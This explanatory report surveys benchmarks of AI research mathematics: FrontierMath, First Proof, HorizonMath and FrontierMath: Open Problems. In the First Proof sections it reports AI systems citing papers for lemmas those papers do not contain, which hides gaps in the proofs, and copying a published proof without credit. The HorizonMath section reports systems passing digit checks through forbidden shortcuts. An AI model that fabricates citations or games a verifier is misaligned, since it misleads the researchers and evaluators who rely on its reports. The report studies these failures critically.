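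Researchers could better judge whether a model's solution is new if they knew what the model was trained on. OLMo 3's training data is public, so they can search it for a solution, or for its key step, before calling the solution new. A more ambitious experiment would remove all examples of a technique, such as de Moivre's substitution, from the data, train a model from scratch and see whether it reinvents the technique. This would extend OMEGA's control to the whole of training, but it would be expensive, and a technique can be hard to recognize when it appears in other branches of mathematics. Open problems have no published solutions for a model to recall, but whether the solutions found so far contain new ideas is disputed.

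## FrontierMath Tiers 1–4: research-level questions with checkable answers

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred questions whose authors have kept the solutions unpublished, so the questions are new to every AI system without being open problems. The research institute Epoch AI released it in November 2024, when leading models scored over 90% on GSM8K and MATH but solved fewer than 2% of the FrontierMath problems. By September 2026, AI systems had solved every problem in the hardest tier at least once. The early scores were probably too low, because Epoch later found errors in 42% of the problems. Some correct answers also came from shortcuts that the problem authors had not intended.

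### Answers that are hard to guess

More than 60 mathematicians, including professors, IMO question writers and Fields Medalists, helped create the first problems. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. Each answer must be something a program can compare with a key, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula. It must also be "guessproof", meaning that someone who has not done the mathematics has less than a 1% chance of guessing it, which rules out yes-or-no questions. Other mathematicians checked each problem for mistakes, ambiguity and easy shortcuts.

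Epoch sorts the problems into four tiers. Tier 1 is about as hard as difficult undergraduate or olympiad mathematics, Tier 2 is for graduate students, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory research of an early doctoral student, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Professors and postdocs wrote most of Tier 4, which Epoch added in July 2025. Each turned the result of a research project of perhaps a few weeks into a question with a checkable answer.

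In the test described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model can reason at length and run Python code. It then submits a short Python function that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. The model is prompted to explain its reasoning, but the explanation doesn't affect the score.

### A polynomial of degree 19

Epoch has published 12 of the problems. In one of the first samples, the solver must find a polynomial p of degree 19 such that the curve p(x) = p(y) splits into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. The polynomial must have real coefficients, contain only odd powers of x, start with x¹⁹, and end with −19x. The answer is p(19).

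A smaller case shows the idea. If p(x) = x³ − 3x, then

p(x) − p(y) = (x − y)(x² + xy + y² − 3),

so the curve p(x) = p(y) consists of a line and an ellipse. This polynomial is special because replacing x with t + 1/t turns it into t³ + 1/t³. Every degree has a polynomial like this, and mathematicians know the family, after a change of scale, as the Chebyshev polynomials.

For degree 19, write x = t + 1/t and y = s + 1/s. The equation p(x) = p(y) becomes

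t¹⁹ + 1/t¹⁹ = s¹⁹ + 1/s¹⁹,

which holds when s¹⁹ equals t¹⁹ or 1/t¹⁹. So s must be t or 1/t, multiplied by one of the 19 complex numbers whose 19th power is 1. The number 1 itself gives the line y = x. The other 18 numbers pair off and give nine ellipses, so the curve has ten pieces. The last term of this polynomial is also −19x, as the problem requires.

To find p(19), a solver can start with 2 and 19, then repeatedly multiply the latest number by 19 and subtract the one before it. This gives 359, 6,802 and 128,879 for degrees 2, 3 and 4, and eventually 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179 for degree 19.

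Nobody will guess that number, but a solver who remembers the Chebyshev polynomials can find it and get full marks without proving that no other polynomial meets the conditions. That proof takes some group theory and is half of the argument.

### From 2% to 98%

Epoch first tested six models on FrontierMath, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Fields medallist Terence Tao thought that, without a real expert in the field, the only way to solve the problems in the near term would be for someone like a graduate student to work with AI and algebra software. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that the best model, GPT-5, had reached 24.83% by September 2025. In 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3.

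Epoch intended Tier 4 to stay difficult for longer, and wrote that AI might not solve some of its problems for decades. When the tier appeared, the highest score was about 5%. The table gives later percentage scores on the original problems and on the version Epoch corrected in June 2026.

| System | Original Tier 4 | Corrected Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | – |
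| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38 | – |
| AI co-mathematician | 48 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 35 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 83 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 90 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 98 |

The scores are not strictly comparable, because the testing conditions changed. In November 2025 Epoch AI let models generate ten times as much text while reasoning, after many had reached the earlier limit, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The AI co-mathematician, a Google system for helping mathematicians with research, had no limit. Epoch's staff entered the problems themselves so that the developers could not see them, according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026).

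Small score differences also mean little on so few problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across both.

The 98% for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. In September 2026, Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, 14 months after its launch. Epoch now also tests models on problems that no human has solved, in FrontierMath: Open Problems and FrontierMath Erdős.

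### Errors in 42% of the problems

When FrontierMath launched, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error, based on a second review of a random sample. OpenAI later found more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch began an audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 looked for suspicious problems, which mathematicians then reviewed. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the AI review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

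The final count was higher, at 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed 5 from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4. The corrected benchmark has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4.

Such an error can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. The statement of one published problem contained a mistake, and several models correctly answered the question as written, but their answer was not the one the author intended. Few outsiders could have caught similar errors in the other problems, because Epoch kept nearly all the problems private.

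If a share e of the problems have wrong keys, a model that solves a share s of the sound ones will score about

s × (1 − e).

With e = 0.42, a perfect model would score 58%. This is the worst case, because some of the errors may not have changed the answer. If only a third of the problems were fatally flawed, the ceiling would be 67%.

Epoch's 2024 conclusion still holds after this correction. A score of 2% becomes 3.4% at most, so that year's models could solve very few of the problems. Later conclusions are less secure. By October 2025, models had between them solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch concluded that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within their reach, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. The audit then found errors in 43% of Tiers 1–3, which leaves 57% without known errors. The two 57% figures match by coincidence, because models may have solved some of the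 flawed problems and failed some of the sound ones. But errors in the answer keys may explain much of what looked like a limit on the models.

On the corrected problems, GPT-5.5 led Tiers 1–3 with 85%, and its Tier 4 score rose from 35% (17 of 48 private problems) to 73% (30 of 41). Epoch had corrected at most 12 of those 41, so GPT-5.5 solved at least 18 unchanged problems, up from at most 17 before. The corrections therefore cannot explain all of the rise, and luck or different settings must have helped a little. Even so, the original 35% was only about half the share of research-level questions that GPT-5.5 could answer.

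The ranking of models is more reliable, since an error in the answer key usually deprives every model of the same point. Errors can still change the ranking when scores are close. In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems, each worth about two percentage points, and had to adjust the scores of five models.

### OpenAI's funding and access

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and it commissioned and owns the 300 problems that made up the original Tiers 1–3. The arrangement became controversial after OpenAI announced a strong result for its o3 model and people learned that the company had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), Epoch and OpenAI responded that a verbal agreement prohibited OpenAI from training on the problems. Outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept such a promise.

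The main safeguard is to withhold some of the problems and solutions from OpenAI. For the version used until June 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20. If OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions, the models should do better on the problems whose solutions it had than on the rest.

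GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the rest. In Tier 4, it scored lower on the problems OpenAI could see (25%) than on those it could not (55%). Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. GPT-5.2 Pro also scored lower on the visible Tier 4 problems, solving 5 of 28, compared with 10 of the 20 withheld ones.

These results are reassuring but not conclusive. The withheld Tier 4 problems may be easier, which could hide a benefit from access. A better test would compare the scores of other companies' models on the same two groups of problems. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI could also read the problems whose solutions it lacked, so it could have collected relevant training material without raising the score on one group more than on the other.

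High scores by companies without OpenAI's exclusive access are stronger evidence that such scores do not depend on it. Google's AI co-mathematician set a record on the original Tier 4, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 90% on the corrected version.

### The right number without the proof

A more basic objection is that a right answer may not show mathematical reasoning. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its small reasoning model o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath problems, and 28% of those in Tier 3, when it could run Python. Critics found this hard to reconcile with the model's failures on proof problems from school competitions. It also scored close to zero on the 2025 USAMO.

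The critics argued that solving a problem with a numerical answer often depends more on knowledge and careful calculation than on ideas. Organisers of school competitions find it surprisingly difficult to write creative problems in this format. The small difference between scores on Tier 3 and on the whole benchmark also suggested that the tiers, which reflect difficulty for people, were a poor guide to difficulty for models. A score of 30% might then mean that 30% of the problems in each tier happened to need few ideas.

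Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician on the project, replied that OpenAI had let o3-mini reason for far longer than ordinary users could. Glazer had read the model's reasoning and found it fairly good at catching its own mistakes and backtracking until it was confident in a solution. In Epoch's own test, o3-mini scored only 11%, and Epoch has suggested that OpenAI used more computing power, a better harness or a different selection of problems. Glazer's reply weakens the comparison with the USAMO, where the model had less time to think, but it does not settle whether the model's right answers rested on valid arguments.

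Later evidence shows that some did not. According to 量子位, the models' solutions to the first three Tier 4 problems they solved all relied on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified. Other solutions were valid but took an easier route. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 solved two problems by Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, using numerical shortcuts he had not intended.

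A solver can find even a very large answer by extending a pattern from small cases. Suppose a problem asks for the number of ways to cover a strip of 100 squares with tiles that are one or two squares long. A program can count the ways for lengths 1 to 6 and get 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13. A solver who notices that each number is the sum of the previous two can continue to the correct answer, 573,147,844,013,817,084,101, without a proof. The proof is easy here, since the last tile covers either one square or two, but in a research problem it may be most of the work.

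Models can also find shortcuts in the literature, which Epoch allows them to do. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author had not known about. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that ChatGPT Agent, the only model in the comparison that could search the web, had solved 14 problems that no other model had. Finding and adapting an obscure result is a useful research skill, but it differs from the skill the problem's author meant to test.

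A correct final answer is good evidence of understanding when the problem is chosen so that shortcuts lead to wrong answers. One Tier 4 author believed that models kept getting a problem wrong because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. The author had run into the same problem in research and had discovered that the truth was more subtle only by attempting a proof.

Some authors also read the models' solutions and liked them. The number theorist Ken Ono reviewed a solution by GPT-5.2 generally favourably, but found its explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. Joel Hass, who studies low-dimensional geometry, responded to a correct answer by suggesting a harder version of the problem, which GPT-5.2 Pro also solved. Pantone said that GPT-6 Astra's solution to the last unsolved Tier 4 problem was quite close to the intended one, unlike the numerical shortcuts of earlier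 models.

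## First Proof: unpublished research problems judged by referees

FrontierMath checks final answers, which left room for shortcuts even on research-level questions. First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, instead asks AI systems for complete proofs and has specialists referee them, much as a journal would. Mathematicians contribute questions from their own research that they have already solved with short proofs they never posted. The problems are therefore natural and solvable, and models should not have seen the solutions in training. The project ran three batches of ten problems in 2026. The best system passed six problems in June and nine in October, but referees still complained about poor writing and missing credit to earlier work.

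### February: ten questions and no marking scheme

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presented the first batch of questions, which eleven mathematicians organised. Most were lemmas, smaller results that the organisers needed for a larger theorem, with proofs of about five pages or less. The organisers had tried about 20 questions on models such as GPT-5.2 Pro and dropped any for which a model found an existing answer they had missed. They posted their own solutions in encrypted form and released them on 13 February. Until then, anyone could attempt the questions with any system and full internet access.

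The organisers did not call First Proof a benchmark, because it had too few questions and no grading scheme. Marking soon became the main difficulty. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, language models solved at least six of the ten problems between them, but some solutions were nearly impossible to check. In some cases it was unclear how much of the work people had done.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the company's ten solutions had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI wrote in *First Proof submissions* that its staff picked the best of a few attempts for some problems, and that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos reported AI solutions to two problems but were still auditing them. Because people and models worked together during the week, these results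 don't show what a model could do alone.

### June: thirty referees and 39 solutions

The organisers ran every test in the second batch themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each system could use only publicly available models. It received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer them without human help. The contributors' own proofs could now be up to eight pages long, and another expert checked each one. Contributors also wrote down in advance how new and difficult they thought their solution was.

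Four systems took part: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by academic teams. They produced 39 solutions, because a technical failure at OpenAI cost the ProofCouncil harness its answer to one problem. The organisers gave the solutions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so that the thirty referees did not know which system had written what. Two or three specialists read each solution and chose one of four verdicts:

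- Essentially flawless.
- Minor revisions, for errors that are easy to correct.
- Major revisions, for a flaw that would take significant work to repair.
- Reject, for a strategy that nobody could clearly salvage.

The first two verdicts count as a pass. A referee unsure whether to ask for minor or major revisions had to consider whether a mathematician in the field could make the correction without further review. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below minor revisions, even if its writing or citations were bad. Nature described this as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

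| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | – | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Some verdicts were close, and Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives ProofCouncil six or seven passes and ChatGPT four or five. Momus's developers said timeouts had corrupted its run, so its score probably understates its ability.

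The time people had needed to solve a problem did not reliably predict whether the systems could solve it. All four systems passed a topology problem that had taken its contributors a few hours. Two of the three systems that answered a problem about lattices also passed, though it had taken two mathematicians four to five months of serious effort. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that Larry Guth had solved in about two weeks, working on it a third of the time.

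The most impressive solution addressed whether a randomly changing system can have more than one distribution that stays the same over time. The contributors had spent four to five weeks on the proof because one term in the equation was too irregular for the classical methods. ProofCouncil found a way to control that term, which let it use a classical method. Along the way, it proved something stronger than the contributors had. The proof cost $313 to produce, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

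### A problem about weighted coins

Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov contributed a problem that is easier to follow. Several coins share a total weight of 1, and each lands heads with probability p. The average combined weight of the coins showing heads is p. For which values of p is the chance of reaching this average at least p, however the weight is divided?

If one coin has all the weight, the chance is exactly p. Three coins of equal weight rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2. With p = 0.4, for example, at least two of them must land heads, and the chance of that is

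3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352,

which is less than 0.4. Two equal coins rule out every p between 1/2 and 1, because both must land heads, which has a chance of only p². The hard part is the range up to 1/3.

An argument by Noga Alon and three co-authors settles the values 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. For p = 1/k, they paint each coin at random in one of k colours. The colours share a total weight of 1, so at least one colour has a weight of 1/k or more. The colours are interchangeable, so the chance that red has at least this weight is at least 1/k. Each coin is red with probability 1/k, the same as its chance of landing heads, so the bound also holds for the coins that land heads.

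For p = 2/7, the argument uses seven colours and counts both red and blue as heads. It is then enough to show that at least 6 of the 21 pairs of colours always have a combined weight of at least 2/7, since 6/21 = 2/7. ProofCouncil proved a lemma about pairs that covers every p of the form 2/k with k at least 6. The referees judged this result correct and apparently new.

Milojević and Sudakov noticed that the general version of this counting problem is a well-known open question, the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, about how many subsets of a list of numbers must have a sum of at least zero. They used a weak form of the conjecture, proved by another mathematician, to prove the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil had reduced its problem to a case of the same conjecture but did not identify it as such.

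The human proof therefore covers an unbroken but tiny range, while ProofCouncil's covers separate values of ordinary size. Neither answers the whole question, which Milojević and Sudakov suspect may be about as hard as the conjecture. Passing here means giving a correct and novel partial answer. ProofCouncil's proof showed some ingenuity but lacked the knowledge of related mathematics that the contributors considered the main point of their solution.

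ChatGPT 5.5 Pro tried to prove the inequality for all p up to 1/3, which is probably the right answer. Its proof relied on two lemmas, which it attributed to published works that do not contain them, and one lemma is close to another open conjecture. Both referees rejected the proof. If the organisers had marked only the final answer, they might well have preferred ChatGPT's solution to ProofCouncil's.

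### October: a penalty for wrong proofs

The third batch allowed proofs of up to twelve pages and tested five systems. Thirty referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists the number of problems on which each system's average correctness score reached the pass mark of 0.5.

| System | Models used | Problems passed |
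|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and three others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

In June, a system lost nothing by submitting a bad proof, though a referee still had to read it. In October, a bad proof could score below zero. First Proof (2026) explains the penalty as a way to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. Suppose, for example, that a right proof earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and no answer earns 0. If a proof has a chance q of being right, its expected score is

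q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1,

so it pays to submit only when q is above one half.

Siege, a harness from Anthropic, passed three problems and submitted nothing for some of the others. MerLean passed one more problem, but a mathematician who has to check every proof might still prefer a system with fewer passes if it also submitted fewer wrong proofs. A count of passes alone would not show how many wrong proofs each system submitted.

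Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, and referees found major errors in everything it submitted. They judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof concludes that open-weight models are much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI measured across general benchmarks. That may be true, but the evidence comes from one model, Kimi K3, in one harness, and the model might have done better in another. The next batch, in January 2027, will test open-weight systems separately to find out how they fail.

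### Credit to earlier work and clear writing

A proof can be correct and still mislead readers about where its ideas came from. In June, Richard Schwartz contributed a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had proved in a recent paper. He expected that a good graduate student who knew the paper could solve the variant fairly quickly, but that anyone else might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. ProofCouncil followed the paper line by line in places and used the same labels, but never cited it. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a human author who did this would be accused of plagiarism.

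Omitting the citation is poor scholarly etiquette, and it also makes the proof harder to evaluate, because a reader who did not know Schwartz's paper could easily mistake a good adaptation for an original discovery.

False citations are worse, because they can hide a gap in the proof. On Guth's geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to one of Guth's earlier papers, which contains no such theorem. In another solution, it cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, and that difference was the crux of the problem. The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

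Referees flagged missing or incorrect citations in at least 8 of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's 10 solutions. GPT-6 Astra did better in October, but only 4 of its 10 solutions had adequate citations. One likely reason is that a model can learn an argument in training without learning who first made it, so finding the source is a separate task from writing the proof. ProofCouncil, which uses Astra, had adequate citations in 7 of 10 solutions, suggesting that extra checking helps.

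The systems also had trouble with exposition. In June, they often explained routine steps in great detail and then dismissed the hardest step as following from "standard arguments", although readers need more detail on the hardest step and less on the routine ones. Even in October, a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition.

### What a harness adds, and what it costs

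GPT-6 Astra's run in October cost $36 and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. The extra $1,852 bought two additional passes and better citations. ProofCouncil's $1,888 would pay for about 52 Astra runs, but someone would then have to work out which proofs were correct, and a harness does much of that checking itself.

Spending more does not reliably help. In June, the UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model it was built on, and passed the same five problems. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and passed three fewer problems than Astra did alone. ProofCouncil's advantage may come partly from its models, since it could use the stronger Astra Pro along with Claude and Gemini.

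Costs are falling. OpenAI's run in June cost $117, and ProofCouncil's cost about $3,200. First Proof still raises the concern that basic research may come to depend on who can afford the computing power.

### Ten short problems at a time

Ten problems are too few to measure ability precisely. If we treat them as a random sample, a score of 7 out of 10 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so ProofCouncil's lead over Astra could easily be luck.

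Comparing batches is also risky. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems in October than in June. The ProofCouncil comparison apparently counts a June problem it never got to answer as solved, since it had only six passes. *From Solvers to Research* warns against combining the two batches into a single success rate, because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

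The problems were also screened against models, so they are not a random sample of research questions. Before the June test, contributors tried their problems on several models, with a 30-minute limit, and the models solved none of the ten final problems. The organisers dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a published result. This screening keeps out easy problems, but it makes a score of 50% a poor guide to the share of all such questions that a model could solve.

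The greatest practical limit is the need for specialists to mark the proofs. Once the organisers publish the solutions, they may end up in a later model's training data, so testing that model fairly requires ten new problems and another team of specialists. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that grading AI proofs is painful and thankless. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the June solutions and referee reports to test automatic graders, which might eventually take over some of the work. But specialists still have to provide the judgements used to check those graders.

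The referees also have to make difficult choices. They debated whether one of ProofCouncil's June solutions deserved major revisions or rejection, because it relied on a claim they believed but could not readily prove. Having more referees would make such verdicts more consistent but also more expensive.

The page limit excludes long arguments and the work of building a theory over several papers, though a short proof can still take months to find. The organisers set the limit at five pages in February, partly because of what public models could then do, and have since raised it to twelve.

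A more basic limit is that the solver is given the question. In June, four of the ten problems also stated the result to prove. The other six left the solver to find the answer, and Momus twice tried to prove a wrong answer. In every case, a mathematician had already decided what was worth asking and knew that a short proof existed, which is not assured for an open problem.

Abouzaid and colleagues point out that Grigori Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture only because William Thurston and Richard Hamilton had developed new ways of thinking about the problem. The same applies to smaller results. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), writes that finding the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. Many of First Proof's questions are lemmas of this kind, so their contributors may have done the harder part before the test began.

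## Open problems as a benchmark

First Proof used problems that its contributors had already solved, so referees could compare an AI system's proof with one they trusted. Open problems have no known solutions, so a benchmark built from them has no answer key. Such a benchmark can still grade answers in two ways. HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems require an object that is hard to find but easy to test, such as a large grid of numbers with a special property, and use a program to test it. FrontierMath Erdős requires a proof written in Lean, which a computer can check.

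AI systems have solved a few problems in each of these benchmarks and failed most of those they tried. The failures are hard to interpret, because some problems may have no solution of the required kind, and a model may find a proof but fail to write it in Lean.

### Successes without failures

By the summer of 2026, AI companies had announced solutions to several famous open problems. Terence Tao pointed out in a lecture that year that this evidence did not come from controlled experiments. According to the summary of his argument in *FrontierMath Erdős*, companies announce successes but not failures, often leave out the cost, and do not make clear how much people helped. It can also be unclear how much of a solution already existed in the literature. *FrontierMath Erdős* adds that nobody had compared different models on the same problems.

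A benchmark addresses most of these complaints by fixing the problems and the budget in advance and reporting every result. The problems are also open, so a model has no published solution to recite.

### Hard to find, easy to check

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark of research problems whose solutions are much easier to check than to find. Similarly, it takes some trial and error to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but only a moment to check that 89 × 97 = 8,633. HorizonMath has grown from 101 problems to 113. Of these, 103 are open, and the other ten have known solutions and serve as a comparison. AI agents searched the research literature for candidates, and human experts narrowed down the list.

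Some problems can be solved only by beating a published record. In one, the solver must write seven rows of six whole numbers. Each row must start at 0 and increase. A row has 15 differences between pairs of its numbers, and all 105 differences across the seven rows must be distinct. The largest number in the grid should be as small as possible. It must be at least 105, because 105 different positive whole numbers cannot all be smaller than that. The published record is 112, so any valid grid with a largest number of 111 or less counts as a solution. A program can check the differences almost instantly.

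Most HorizonMath problems instead ask for a closed form, which is a finite formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only approximate. For example, one integral from a 2024 paper has a value of about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro found the formula

Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits. The verifier, the program that checks the answer, requires at most 20.

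Matching digits are strong evidence that a formula is correct, but not proof. For example, e^(π√163) differs from a whole number by less than a trillionth but is not one. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a matching formula as a conjecture until someone proves it.

A solver can also match the digits without discovering anything, for example by integrating numerically, which is how the researchers got their reference value. HorizonMath forbids this and uses a language model to screen answers for numerical integration, hard-coded constants and similar shortcuts. The table shows how often the screening mattered for six of the nine systems.

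| System | Known solutions (of 10) | Open problems (of 103) | Right digits, forbidden method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 7 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 0 | 6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 9% of the problems. If the researchers had checked only the digits, it would have scored 53%. The score therefore depends heavily on the judgement of a language model, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may miss loopholes or reject unusual but valid formulas. Experts checked the six solutions to open problems.

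A problem can also be open because few people have tried it. The paper that contained the integral gave no closed form, but this does not show that anyone had looked hard for one. Wang and colleagues rated the integral and two of the other five problems as probably solvable with known techniques, and thought the remaining three required significant new insights. No system solved a problem from their top level, where a solution would be a major breakthrough.

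### Four levels of importance

FrontierMath: Open Problems tries to ensure that its problems matter to mathematicians. Epoch AI released a pilot version with 14 problems in January 2026 and expanded it to 50 in July. Mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik reviews them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers:

- Moderately interesting: someone posed the problem at least ten years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it.
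- Solid result: a strong researcher in the area would be happy with a solution as a typical piece of their work.
- Major advance: mathematicians across a broad area, such as number theory, would take note.
- Breakthrough: most mathematicians would want to know about the result, and it could be among the best of the year.

In the pilot, contributors guessed how long the best-suited mathematician would need for a 50% chance of solving each problem. Besiroglu and colleagues report guesses ranging from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, though many contributors warned that theirs might be no better than noise.

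Each problem has its own verifier. Some verifiers only check one object. If a problem instead asks for a construction that works for every whole number, the model submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on a selection of large numbers for which nobody knows a construction. An algorithm that passes probably works in general, but it could still fail on a number that wasn't tested.

Epoch tests the verifiers on variants of the problems with known solutions. It also sells access to the verifiers, and as of November 2026 OpenAI was the only buyer. A company with a verifier can test as many candidate solutions as it likes, which is an advantage when the check is hard to program.

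### A Hadamard matrix of order 668

The best-known problem in the set needs only a simple verifier. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns. Here is one of order 4, meaning that it has four rows and four columns:

```
+ + + +
+ − + −
+ + − −
+ − − +
```

Any order n above 2 must be a multiple of 4. To see why, flip the signs in some columns so that the first row is all pluses. This does not change where rows agree, so the second and third rows each have n/2 pluses. Suppose they both have a plus in *a* columns. Then there are n/2 − a columns where only the second row has a plus, and n/2 − a where only the third does. The two rows must disagree in n/2 columns, so

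2(n/2 − a) = n/2,

which gives n = 4a.

University of Waterloo's *New matrices* states the Hadamard conjecture as the claim that a Hadamard matrix exists for every order that is a multiple of 4. Mathematicians know many ways to build these matrices. For example, four copies of a Hadamard matrix, one with its signs reversed, form a Hadamard matrix of twice the order. *Constructing Hadamard matrices* (2026) also describes two constructions that start from a prime or prime power q. One gives a matrix of order q + 1 when q is one less than a multiple of 4, and the other gives a matrix of order 2(q + 1) when q is one more than a multiple of 4.

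None of these methods gives order 668. Doubling does not work because half of 668 is 334, which is not a multiple of 4. The other two methods would need q to be 667 or 333, but neither is a prime power (667 = 23 × 29 and 333 = 9 × 37). More specialised constructions had filled most of the other gaps. Before August 2026, 668 was the smallest order without a known matrix, and the only other gaps up to 1,208 were 716, 892 and 1,132, according to *Smallest unsolved instance of the Hadamard conjecture*.

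A grid of this size has 446,224 entries, so there are 2^446,224 ways to fill it, far too many for any computer to try. Checking one grid means comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes about 149 million simple steps, or seconds on an ordinary laptop. Smarter searches also become difficult well below order 668. The method in *Generating Hadamard matrices with transformers*, which combines a neural network with local search, reached order 244 at most.

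In August 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a Hadamard matrix of order 668 and credited three people and Claude. The matrix proves that one of that order exists, but it reveals little about how the team found it. *New Hadamard matrices* guesses that the method combined new ideas with a very strong model, a lot of computing power and a harness that kept improving near misses. Besiroglu and colleagues had warned in January that a company might solve a problem with a month of supercomputer time and less insight than expected. A verifier would still accept such a solution.

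### Problems withdrawn and relabelled

Epoch has revised the benchmark several times. The first of its problems to be solved by an AI system was a conjecture about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Will Brian and Paul Larson published the conjecture in 2019 but could not prove it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that two users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and that three other leading models could also solve the problem at least some of the time. Brian had rated the problem moderately interesting and expected a solution to be publishable.

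In July, Epoch removed the problem because it no longer considered it notable enough. In March, it had removed another problem, for which an AI system had produced a solution, because no solution would have been publishable in its own right. Epoch AI (2026) lists these and the other revisions in a dated log.

Besiroglu and colleagues presented the benchmark as a way to record in advance which problems are interesting, so removing problems after AI systems solve them is awkward. If people downgrade every problem that an AI system solves, the count of important solutions will never rise. In this case there was a good reason, since problems had to be at least ten years old and the conjecture was from 2019. But the pilot had not applied that requirement, and if Epoch had set it earlier, the removal would not have raised doubts.

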